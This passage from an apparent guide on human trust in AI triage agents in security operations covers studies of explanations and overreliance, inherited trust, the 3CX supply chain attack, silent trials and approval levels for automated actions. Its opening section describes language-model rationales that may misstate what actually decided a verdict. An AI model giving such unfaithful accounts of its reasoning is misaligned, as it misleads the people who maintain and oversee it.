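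A language model's rationale is easy to read, but it may not reflect how the system reached its verdict. The model may have written it after settling on an answer, or left out whatever decided the answer, such as an alarming word in the alert's title. A model that reasons before it answers, like the one CrowdStrike trained, can draw on that reasoning for its verdict, but the verdict may not depend on it. A SOC can test a rationale by changing the fact it cites and running the model again. For example, if the rationale says that the "admin" account doesn't exist, the SOC can change the input so that it does. If the verdict stays the same, the missing account probably didn't decide it.

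A rationale that misreports the model's reasons matters less to the analyst who has to close the ticket than to the person who maintains the detector. The analyst needs to know whether someone is attacking host01, and the rationale can still include true facts about the logins, which one search of the log will confirm. The maintainer needs the real reasons, because a detector that reacts only to the name "admin" will fail as soon as an attacker guesses a different name.

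Similar past cases usually show nothing about how the detector works, since a separate search finds them. They also take the longest to check, because the analyst has to open old tickets and decide whether their labels were right. But in this example they are the most useful of the four. Addresses that begin with 192.168 are private, so the logins came from inside the organisation's own network. The source could be a scanner or a machine that an intruder already controls, both of which appear in the past cases, or it could be a forgotten script with an old password. The weights and the rationale leave this out, although looking up the device might identify the source.

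Rastogi and colleagues show how eight explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, would treat the log line. Nearly all of them highlight the invalid user, the name "admin" and the address, which an analyst would see by reading the line.

### What analysts ask for

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners recruited in 2021 and 2022, before SOCs used today's language models. They described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help. Sixteen people liked similar examples, sixteen liked a history of the suspicious file or address, fifteen liked highlighted features, and fourteen liked a confidence score. Two thought none of these would meet their needs. Only two of the 18 were security analysts and seven were managers, so the answers are a better guide to what people would buy than to what they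 would use during a shift.

Ten of the practitioners wanted explanations to check whether the model was working correctly, and nine wanted them to understand the attack. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the attack. One manager compared machine-learning alerts to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. With fixed rules, the matching rule in principle explains the alert, but the same manager said that staff often had to find the rule's author and ask what it meant.

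The interviewees also suggested limits on similar examples. The manager wanted them from roughly the last 90 to 120 days, since attackers' campaigns change. A developer found that examples from everywhere confused people and that examples from the customer's own network worked better. A security engineer wanted to see how 50 experienced colleagues had prioritised the same kind of alert. That would save time, but if all 50 had followed the same mistaken verdict, their agreement would look like strong evidence. Another engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

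Rastogi and colleagues reached more of the people who handle alerts, surveying 248 SOC staff and interviewing 24 (nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3). Participants recruited one another, so the sample may favour well-connected staff, and the paper gives almost none of the survey's figures. In the interviews, analysts asked for the suspicious indicators and the next step before anything about the model. They wanted a confidence score to come with the logs or past incidents that support it. Several also wanted explanations that connect alerts, because one serious alert is often part of a longer attack. Tier-3 staff were more interested in how the model worked.

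According to the abstract, participants were consistently willing to accept less accurate systems when the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This finding describes what analysts said they would accept. The researchers did not measure how often analysts followed right and wrong verdicts, so it can't show that their trust was calibrated. An analyst who accepts a less accurate system because its explanations sound relevant may be relying on it too much, so the finding could equally be a warning.

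One interviewee reasoned that extra information that was right 60% of the time would save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which ones. But wrong explanations waste time. At that accuracy, the information saves time overall only if a wrong explanation wastes less than 1.5 times as much time as a right one saves, before counting any missed attacks. Analysts in a SOC also learn slowly from experience because they rarely hear about the attacks they dismissed.

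The paper also proposes a curve in which trust rises as explanations become more detailed, peaks, and then falls as detail overwhelms the reader. The researchers built it by rating interview statements for trust and for the complexity of the explanation. They published 20 of these ratings, from ten analysts, and in them average trust only rises, from 4.8 out of 10 for simple explanations to 6.5 for medium ones and 8.3 for complex ones. Some statements praising a box that lists immediate actions were rated as being about complex explanations, though such a box is not complex. Analysts' reports that they skip long explanations during triage are better evidence of overload than the curve.

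Rastogi and colleagues also report a pilot in which analysts triaged ten alerts, but they don't say how many analysts took part. Explanations adapted to the analyst's tier cut the average time from 4.1 minutes to 3.3. Participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% for basic explanations. Matching the model's confidence is the wrong test of calibration, because an analyst who fully trusted the model when it was confident but wrong would pass.

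### Four displays in a triage experiment

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* measured participants' decisions as well as their opinions. Its author, Mona Rajhans, is a manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, including AI assistants. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four displays, in an order that varied between participants. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

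| Display | Accuracy | Time per alert | Workload, 0–100 | Trust score, 0–100 | Changed first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence bar plus rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

The rationale was two or three sentences long and led to the fastest decisions, though newcomers sometimes accepted it without question. The counterfactual display let people move sliders to see what would change the verdict and was the most tiring. The combined display showed the bar first and the rationale on request.

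Each accuracy percentage is based on only 96 judgements. Participants gave about 79 correct answers with the combined display and about 62 with the bar alone. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from 5 to 30 percentage points. The combined display's 11-point lead over the rationale alone could be due to chance by the same calculation. The paper's own test gives much stronger evidence (p = 0.002), a result that would require participants to have performed very similarly.

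The experiment also had no display without an explanation, so it can't show whether explanations helped. The paper doesn't state how often the AI was right. If it was right on nine alerts in ten, someone who agreed with it every time would have scored 90%, above all four averages. The displays with higher accuracy also had higher trust scores, as would happen if they simply led more people to agree with an AI that was usually right.

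Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire and measures how much people trusted the system. Calibration depends on whether they trusted it more when it was right than when it was wrong. The changed judgements could have helped to show this, but Rajhans counts every change without reporting whether it was towards the AI's verdict or away from it. So the results are a reasonable guide to how long each display takes and how tiring it is, but a weak guide to which one helps analysts catch mistakes.

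### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined right and wrong advice separately. They noticed that earlier experiments had mostly used an AI far more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more also made them more accurate, and the AI alone would have done better still. They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Online workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right about 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

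Everyone who got help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without the AI, 89% with its answer and confidence, and 88% when the system also highlighted the words LIME had found most important. No kind of explanation significantly improved on the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

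The logic questions are a particularly useful comparison for language-model rationales. The AI could not explain its answers, so a researcher wrote a short, convincing argument for each, including the wrong ones. These arguments were unrelated to how the AI had chosen its answers. The borrowed justifications in Microsoft's phishing trial were similar, though that trial can't show how much they added to the effect of the wrong verdicts.

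Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in their experiment on confidence scores. On book reviews, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have seen that the highlighted words didn't support the answer.

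### Explanations that make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether effort explains the difference. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

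Researchers asked 731 participants to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. In small and medium mazes, the route made no clear difference, and the small ones were easy to solve without it.

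Another group received the same route as a long written list of lefts, rights, ups and downs. The list contained everything needed to catch a mistake, but people accepted wrong answers about as often as those with no explanation. For a different group, the researchers made mistakes easier to see by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of one cent.

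This supports Banstola and colleagues' view that screenshots made the Companion's drafts easier to verify, but a security alert differs from a maze. A maze route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct, and the researchers made sure that every wrong route crossed one. On an alert, an agent can support a wrong verdict with genuine but irrelevant evidence, as the Companion did on the IP-lookup ticket.

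A designer can copy the blue line more closely by having software check a draft against the log records and mark the first claim they don't support. In the failed-login example, a draft might state that the source is infected when nobody has examined that machine. If the interface marks that sentence, the analyst can find the weak point without reading the rest as carefully. This works only for gaps that software can detect, and people might take an unmarked draft as proof that the verdict is right.

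### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

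The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion with explanation | Suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

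With forcing, the share of correct answers on meals the AI got wrong more than tripled, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer works better than the other two.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they were correct in those cases about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. If those rough figures carried over to an AI that was wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, forcing would produce about 10 more correct answers on those 50 and about 48 fewer on the other 950. Forcing would therefore do more harm than good if all mistakes were equally serious, but it would be worthwhile if the 50 were missed attacks and each did 50 times as much harm as a false escalation.

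People who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews where analysts say which explanations they prefer. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing, so its benefit may vary within a team.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Forcing adds effort before a decision, while ticketing forms often add it afterwards. They let an analyst accept a draft with one click but ask for a reason if the analyst rejects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the mistakes, but presented the figures as an AI's work, without explanations. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong,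 while the other half also had to enter the right one.

Having to enter a correction led workers to flag fewer figures. They missed more real mistakes but raised fewer false objections, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. After adjusting for other differences between workers, the researchers found no difference in accuracy. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A SOC's agent should be wrong far less often, so an awkward form would mostly prevent unnecessary objections, but the few valid objections it prevented could include some that would have caught a missed attack. Asking for the deciding fact both when the analyst accepts the verdict and when they reject it would make the two responses require similar work, though the experiment didn't test this.

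The kind of mistake made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of miscopied numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of mistakes that required applying the task's definitions, even though those definitions were on the screen. Similarly, an analyst with a link to the log can see at once that an agent has miscopied an address. But to recognise that a "drop table" alert came from a furniture order, the analyst needs to know what the company sells, and the link doesn't provide that information.

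Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more mistakes than sceptical ones, but these attitudes were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain this. Getting the first three figures all right or all wrong made no difference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no difference, whereas the payment for each correct maze did. The bonus was small, and most workers could expect to miss it.

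### Triage and long investigations

Nobody has yet compared explanations using professional analysts, real alerts and known AI mistakes together, so any advice has to combine these studies. For fast triage, the best choice is probably a short written rationale that gives the fact most likely to settle the alert and links to the record supporting it. For the failed logins, that would be "192.168.3.45 is the vulnerability scanner, and a scan was scheduled for 10:30", with a link to the schedule. Analysts asked for this kind of local context, and the maze experiment suggests that they will check it if they can do so at a glance. If the agent has found no such fact, the rationale should state what is missing.

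Feature weights have little use in triage, because they tend to repeat what is already in the alert. Counterfactuals are harder to judge. In Rajhans's experiment they took 4.5 seconds longer than a rationale, which adds up to less than four minutes over a shift of fifty alerts. People also found them more tiring, which is a stronger objection because a tired analyst may stop reading them. Counterfactuals could stay behind a button for alerts near the threshold, where a small change would reverse the verdict.

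Similar past cases suit a long investigation, where the analyst has time to open the old tickets and see how each one turned out. Counterfactuals are also more useful there, because they help the analyst decide what to look up next. For example, if the verdict on the logins depends on whether the source is the scanner, the analyst can identify that device first. Feature weights are mainly for the staff who maintain the detector and need to know why it keeps making the same mistake.

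During a long investigation, the analyst could also write down a provisional explanation before opening the agent's verdict. A 30-second delay would nearly triple the time spent on a 17-second alert, but it would hardly matter in a 20-minute investigation. In triage, a SOC could limit this step to a random sample of alerts.

Written accounts become riskier as they get longer. Rastogi and colleagues give an example of how a system could combine three log entries into a story. A login as "admin" fails, "admin" then gains full control of the machine, and a program on it connects to an outside address. In the story, an intruder got in by guessing passwords, took control and may have stolen data. This shows a connection that three separate alerts might hide, but the entries record only one failed login and no successful one. The story also attributes the attack to a technique for the Windows command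 shell, although the entries come from a Unix-like system. A timeline with one log entry per step would have shown the gap between the failed login and the takeover, so the analyst would have known to search for what happened in between.

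## Introducing a system to operators who have no experience of it

Most analysts have an opinion of a new triage agent before they have seen it get anything right or wrong. They may have formed it because their manager approved the agent, a friend at another SOC complains about it, or the same company made their last tool. That opinion affects how they treat the agent's first few hundred verdicts. Because real attacks are scarce, experience can take years to correct the opinion.

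### Inherited trust

Inherited trust is the part of Hoff and Bashir's initial learned trust that comes from other people or from earlier tools. Analysts can also base their initial trust on better evidence. Before using an agent, they can read how it did on last month's alerts from their own network and check the results.

Researchers usually write about reputation or initial trust and don't use the phrase "inherited trust". Munalingal's *AI Agents Don't Earn Trust, They Inherit It*, a post on the blog of the automation company Itential, comes close to the phrase, but it is about agents that work under a company's existing access controls, not what operators believe.

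Operators inherit trust from at least five sources:

| Source | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's approval | Somebody judged the system worth buying | Whether they tested it on this SOC's alerts |
| Supplier's reputation | Earlier products worked well | Whether this version does |
| Colleagues' accounts | It worked, or failed, somewhere else | How many attacks it missed there without anyone noticing |
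| Certification | It met certain requirements on a certain date | Its accuracy, unless the requirements cover that |
| Similar tools | How software of this kind tends to fail | Whether this system fails in the same way |

In the armed forces, employers' approval clearly influences whether operators trust a system. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in defence and security. One, who had spent 23 years in the air force, described trust that passes down the chain of command: "I trust something because I'm told to." Junior staff, trained to act on orders, tended towards this kind of trust, while pilots wanted to keep control themselves. Approval doesn't persuade everyone, however. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which reports a survey experiment with American service members, found that they didn't automatically trust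 AI. Their willingness to work with it depended on technical, operational and oversight conditions.

According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a system's good reputation can raise initial trust, but experts in the task it automates may trust it less. In a SOC, senior analysts would then be more sceptical of a new agent than recent hires, who are less able to spot its mistakes.

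Colleagues' opinions matter because people don't form trust by reasoning alone. Lee and See describe three processes: an analytic one, in which people weigh what they know about a system; an affective one, in which they react emotionally; and an analogical one. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022), a study of software that assigns trouble reports to engineers at Ericsson, describes the analogical process as comparing one's own trust with other people's opinions. Some of the engineers chose higher levels of automation early, and others were sceptical of the machine learning behind the software.

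Nobody could work without some inherited trust. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne give the example of a parachute in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*. The user relies on the parachute by trusting the people who made, maintained and packed it.

People inherit distrust in the same ways. One of Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviewees, who researches how people work with autonomous systems, said that somebody always has a story about a satnav and concludes from it that the new system can't be trusted either. An analyst who has wasted months on false alarms from one detector may dismiss alerts from the next one, even if another company made it.

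### How distrust spreads between components

SOC products often combine several tools in one console, and an operator can judge them separately or together. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) uses the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. Drivers have component-specific trust if they lose trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide trust if they also lose trust in the car's other automated systems.

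In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people monitored two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had an automated aid, and one aid was more reliable than the other. People combined their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system rather than judging each aid separately. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), the aids in Keller and Rice's 2010 article were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and the less reliable one lowered trust in the other. With only two gauges, though, the less reliable aid made up half of the system.

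Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was only 70% reliable in some conditions, and distrust of it spread to the others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports the same design, in which the other seven aids never made a mistake. False alarms spread more distrust than misses did. They made people less ready to act when the good aids raised an alarm, and less ready to assume that all was well when those aids were silent.

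Pooling also makes people trust the bad aid too much. If they averaged two aids that were 100% and 70% reliable, they would treat both as 85% reliable. With seven perfect aids and one 70% reliable aid, the average is about 96%, so people would underrate each good aid by only about 4 points but overrate the bad one by about 26. In a large product with one weak detector, over-reliance on that detector could be a bigger problem than lost trust in the rest.

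Rice and colleagues also found the effect when people only imagined a failure. They asked 94 Americans about an imagined flight and 120 about a trip in a rental car. Some participants in each study read that a device had failed. On the flight, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and in the car, the fuel warning was faulty. These participants trusted the failed device less than those who read about a trip without a failure, and they also had less trust in unrelated devices, such as the landing gear or the brakes. People who disliked automation failures most lost the most trust. Age, sex, education and income made no clear difference. These were opinions about imaginary trips, so they add little to what the gauge experiments show about how operators behave.

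Distrust may spread less between tools that look and work differently. In *The effectiveness of system-wide trust repair strategies* (Atchley, 2023), participants supervised three dissimilar tasks and lost trust only in the automation that became less reliable, although errors in the coding of another task weaken this result. A SOC console that shows every detector's verdict in the same box under the same brand name looks more like the rows of similar gauges that people monitored in the earlier experiments. Giving each detector its own name and accuracy record might keep distrust of one from spreading to the others, but none of these experiments tested that.

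### When it is reasonable to inherit trust

Earlier evidence is a good reason to trust a system if it covers the same version, the same tasks and a similar network. A colleague who praised a system last spring may have used it with a different language model, since suppliers can change the model without changing the product's name. The builders of the university's Companion swapped its model and revised its instructions within a few months. Microsoft's phishing agent also handles some identity and cloud alerts, but an analyst can infer very little about how well it handles them from its results on phishing.

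Networks differ in what activity is normal and in how common attacks are. Suppose an agent flags 80% of attacks and 2% of harmless alerts wherever it runs. At a SOC where one alert in ten is an attack, 82% of the alerts it flags are attacks. That share falls to 29% at a SOC where one alert in 100 is an attack. An operator at the first SOC could honestly recommend the agent to a friend at the second, who would find that most of the alerts it flagged were harmless.

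The gap can be wider still for agents that learn to defend a simulated network. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 experts for *Autonomous Cyber Defence*. One requirement for trustworthiness that emerged was that an agent must work in real environments that differ from the one it trained in. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes testing such agents for British defence and reports differences between the simulated and real set-ups. The company also wants a framework for deciding when an agent is good enough to accept.

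The independence of recommendations matters more than their number. If a manager, a consultant and a colleague all tell an analyst that an agent is 95% accurate, but all three got the figure from the supplier's brochure, the analyst still has only one source for it.

### The 3CX compromise

In March 2023 many organisations had to choose between trusting a detector and trusting 3CX, which supplied phone and video call software to more than 600,000 customers. Attackers had put malicious code into 3CX's desktop app before its release (a supply chain attack), so customers received the code in a genuine update that carried 3CX's digital signature.

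BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023) describes one infected copy of the app, signed on 3 March with a legitimate 3CX certificate. SentinelOne (2023), which makes endpoint detection software, saw a spike in alerts about the app from 22 March. Its product had reacted to the app's behaviour and quarantined the installers by default.

On the same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other security products were also raising the alert. According to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, users in the thread called the alert a false positive and added exceptions so that the app could run. 3CX's support staff joined the thread the following Tuesday, 28 March. BleepingComputer reports that support staff also called the alert a potential false positive in one of the forum's threads.

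On 29 March the security company CrowdStrike observed malicious activity from the signed app. According to CrowdStrike's account, quoted in Splunk's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, the app was contacting the attackers' servers, and in a few cases an intruder was working on the victim's machine by hand. By 31 March 3CX was advising customers to uninstall the desktop app and use the web version, as a reseller explained in Sonic Internet + Voice's *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (2023).

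The Register's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, as saying that staff responded to the warnings by checking the app on VirusTotal, which gave it "the all clear" then and again a few days later. Galea added that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps", which carry calls over the internet. So the company trusted its own product and had also learned from earlier alerts to distrust detectors.

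The evidence that the app was safe was weaker than it looked. A valid signature shows who released a program and that nobody has altered it since, so it can't rule out malicious code added before the signing. Scanners on VirusTotal mostly check a file's contents and can miss new malware, whereas SentinelOne's product had monitored the app as it ran. Testing the app for an afternoon might also have shown nothing, because the malicious code waited about seven days before its next stage, according to Elastic, another security company. Other customers' reports of the same SentinelOne alert could not show whether it was correct, because a faulty detection rule would also have set off alerts everywhere.

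The users were still right that a false positive was the likelier explanation, given what they knew on 22 March. Suppose that one update in 10,000 from established suppliers is malicious, and that a detector flags 90% of malicious updates and 0.1% of harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that a flagged update is malicious is then

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 8%

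An 8% chance of an attack means a false positive is over ten times as likely. But if running a malicious update does 50 times as much harm as blocking a good one, treating an update as an attack is justified when the chance of one is above about 2%. The users seem to have asked which explanation was more likely, when they needed to ask whether an attack was likely enough to act on. Blocking the app caused little disruption, since customers could make calls through the web version while somebody asked SentinelOne what it had detected. Elastic told its customers not to create exceptions for these alerts.

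3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers can post alerts about its software. Staff monitor it and pass the alerts to the security company that raised them. In one undated thread, *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff marked an alert from the security company ESET as a false positive because they had received no updates and no similar reports. Nothing in the thread suggests a real attack, but a lack of news is poor evidence that there wasn't one, since the first customer to report the 22 March alert had no similar reports to point to either.

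### Running the system silently

A SOC can replace much of its inherited trust with evidence by running a new system silently for a few weeks. The system reads live alerts and records its verdicts, while analysts work as before and don't see the verdicts. If they did, the trial would partly measure how often they agree with the system, as the phishing trial showed.

The SOC then compares the two sets of verdicts. Analysts make mistakes too, so a second analyst should re-examine every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, again without knowing the source of each verdict. For this review, the system has to keep a full log of its decisions and the reasons for them, a requirement that Lohn and colleagues call auditability.

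Silent trials count false alarms well but usually include few attacks. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had 11 successful attacks in four years. At that rate, a four-week trial has about a four-in-five chance of containing none. A SOC can fill the gap by replaying the logs of past incidents and having its own testers stage attacks. Staged attacks can measure recall but not precision, because the testers decide how many attacks there are, so the results need a separate column. They also cover only the techniques the testers thought of.

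Operators should see how often an agent is correct on each type of alert. Participants in Microsoft's trial were told only how often each of the agent's two verdicts was correct overall, which was enough because every item was a reported email. An agent that handles several types of alert can be accurate on average and still be nearly useless on one of them.

### Letting operators see it fail

Suppliers' demonstrations usually show a product succeeding, so they prepare operators poorly for when it fails. An army major told Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard that people understand a system's limits only after large field training exercises. Another interviewee admitted that his organisation had added automation to help users but had not trained them enough.

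For a SOC, an exercise could use about twenty alerts from the silent trial, including several the system got wrong. The mistakes should include both attacks it closed and harmless alerts it escalated. Trainees judge each alert with the system's draft in front of them, then learn the correct answer. If six of the twenty drafts are wrong, the trainer also has to explain that the real error rate is much lower, or trainees will learn to distrust the system.

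Mistakes can also come in clusters. At Ericsson, engineers' trust in the software could drop quickly when it assigned several similar reports wrongly within a short time. In a SOC, a single change to a log format could have the same effect by causing twenty identical errors in a morning. Analysts who know this can look for a common cause before they give up on the system.

Telling people about a system's limits in advance seems to steady their trust. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), a study of highly automated driving, found that trust fell after malfunctions and requests to take the wheel, then recovered as the car drove without errors. Telling people about the system beforehand, including its possible limits, prevented this temporary fall. But steady trust is only useful if people also notice the failures, which is a separate question.

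The best-known recent evidence on training and automation bias comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they kept only members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then got advice that was said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

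In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the results for AI advice were:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |

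So wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and experience of AI may be the reason.

The last row of the table suggests another explanation, which is that cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could identify aircraft. With two possible answers, 52% is about what people would get by guessing, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to reject advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five pictures is a rough measure of skill.

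The third row is harder to interpret. About half of the advice was right, so the rejections counted in 44% of all rounds amount to nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. The number of rounds analysed is also about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce. The count of rejections therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no need to change it. If so, it is weak evidence of whether either group distrusted good advice.

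The West Point cadets and the public were also not randomly assigned groups. They differed in sex, nationality, and how many studied science or engineering. The cadets took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, mostly or entirely before chatbots became common. The study shows that these cadets made fewer errors of one kind on one task. It can't show that a training course would do the same for analysts, or which parts of the cadets' education the course would need to include. It also didn't test whether people notice an attack when the system gives no warning. A SOC with enough new staff could learn more by giving half of them the failure exercise, then comparing the two halves before giving it to the rest.

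Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told that it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, but in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets trusted it more because of a statement about testing. That is sensible when such statements are true, but it means that an operator's trust can only be as good as the information they have about what was tested.

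### What to record at handover

When the trial and training are over, whoever ran them should give the operators a short record of what they tested and when. This one is for an invented agent:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Triage agent 3.2, with the language model and instructions in use on 1 October 2026 |
| Silent trial | 5 October to 1 November 2026, on the head office network and company email |
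| Correct answers | One analyst judged every alert without seeing the agent's verdict; a second re-examined all disagreements and 100 random agreements |
| Not tested | Factory network, changes to cloud administrator accounts, prompt injection |
| Known failures | Often calls developers' tunnels malicious; cannot see the schedule of approved maintenance |
| Record expires | On any change of model, instructions or data sources, and on 1 April 2027 at the latest |

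The results go in a second table, with counts instead of percentages so that readers can see how much evidence there is:

| Alert type | Live alerts | Real attacks among them | Flagged by the agent | Real attacks flagged | Staged attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported phishing | 620 | 74 | 80 | 61 | None staged |
| Impossible traveler | 410 | 3 | 22 | 3 | 37 of 40 |
| Tunnelling service | 95 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 7 of 12 |

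Across all three types, the agent was right on 1,043 of 1,125 live alerts, or 93%. An analyst who heard only that figure would trust it far too much on tunnels, where it missed five of the twelve staged attacks and raised 31 false alarms. On phishing, most of its warnings are right, but it closes about one malicious email in six as harmless. On impossible travel, 19 of its 22 warnings were false. It caught all three real attacks, but an agent that catches only 37% of attacks would do the same one time in twenty. The 40 staged attacks are much better evidence, and they suggest that it catches between about 80% and 98% of attacks of that kind.

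Analysts who join the SOC in February will still have no experience of the system, but they will now base their trust on the record. They can check whether the version number in its first line matches the one on their screen. If the screen shows 3.4, the figures are for an earlier version, and the SOC needs to test the new one.

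## Deciding which actions the system may take without approval

Once operators know what a system does well and badly, somebody has to decide what it may do on its own. A wrong verdict in a draft report wastes some of an analyst's time, but a wrong action can stop a whole office from working. Delay is also a risk, since the right action may achieve nothing if it comes too late.

Suppose that at 2:10 in the morning an agent finds signs of ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment for the key) on an employee's laptop. It could isolate the laptop, which means cutting it off from every machine except the one that manages it. A SOC can give the agent four levels of authority over this action:

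| Level | What the agent does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Writes "isolate this laptop" in its report | The laptop stays connected |
| Act after approval | Pages an analyst, who can start the isolation with one click | The laptop stays connected |
| Act unless vetoed | Pages an analyst and waits ten minutes for an objection | The laptop goes offline at 2:20 |
| Act and report | Isolates the laptop and then tells an analyst | The laptop goes offline at 2:10 |

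The last column matters most at night. If nobody is awake to answer, requiring approval has the same effect as only recommending an action, and allowing a veto has the same effect as "act and report" with a ten-minute delay. So whichever mode its policy names, a SOC that staffs its desk only in office hours is really choosing whether the system recommends actions or takes them after six o'clock.

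### What approval costs

Lohn and colleagues (2023) note that an agent that waits for a person at every step loses its speed advantage, but that some actions, such as stopping a service or wiping a computer, are risky. They add that human defenders rarely have full authority either. A SOC can therefore start from the rules it already has for junior analysts.

How much the wait for approval matters depends on the attack. The night before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released malware that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers analysed it and published signatures within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. Other attacks leave more time. Copying large files is slow, and Lohn and colleagues' interviewees said that even automated attackers may work slowly to avoid detection. But attackers are automating more of their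 work. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2025) dates the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025.

The cost rule for escalating alerts also works here, with different costs. Let p be the chance that the laptop is infected, D the extra damage an intruder does while the agent waits for approval, and I the damage from isolating a healthy laptop until somebody reconnects it. Acting at once is then cheaper when

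p > I / (I + D)

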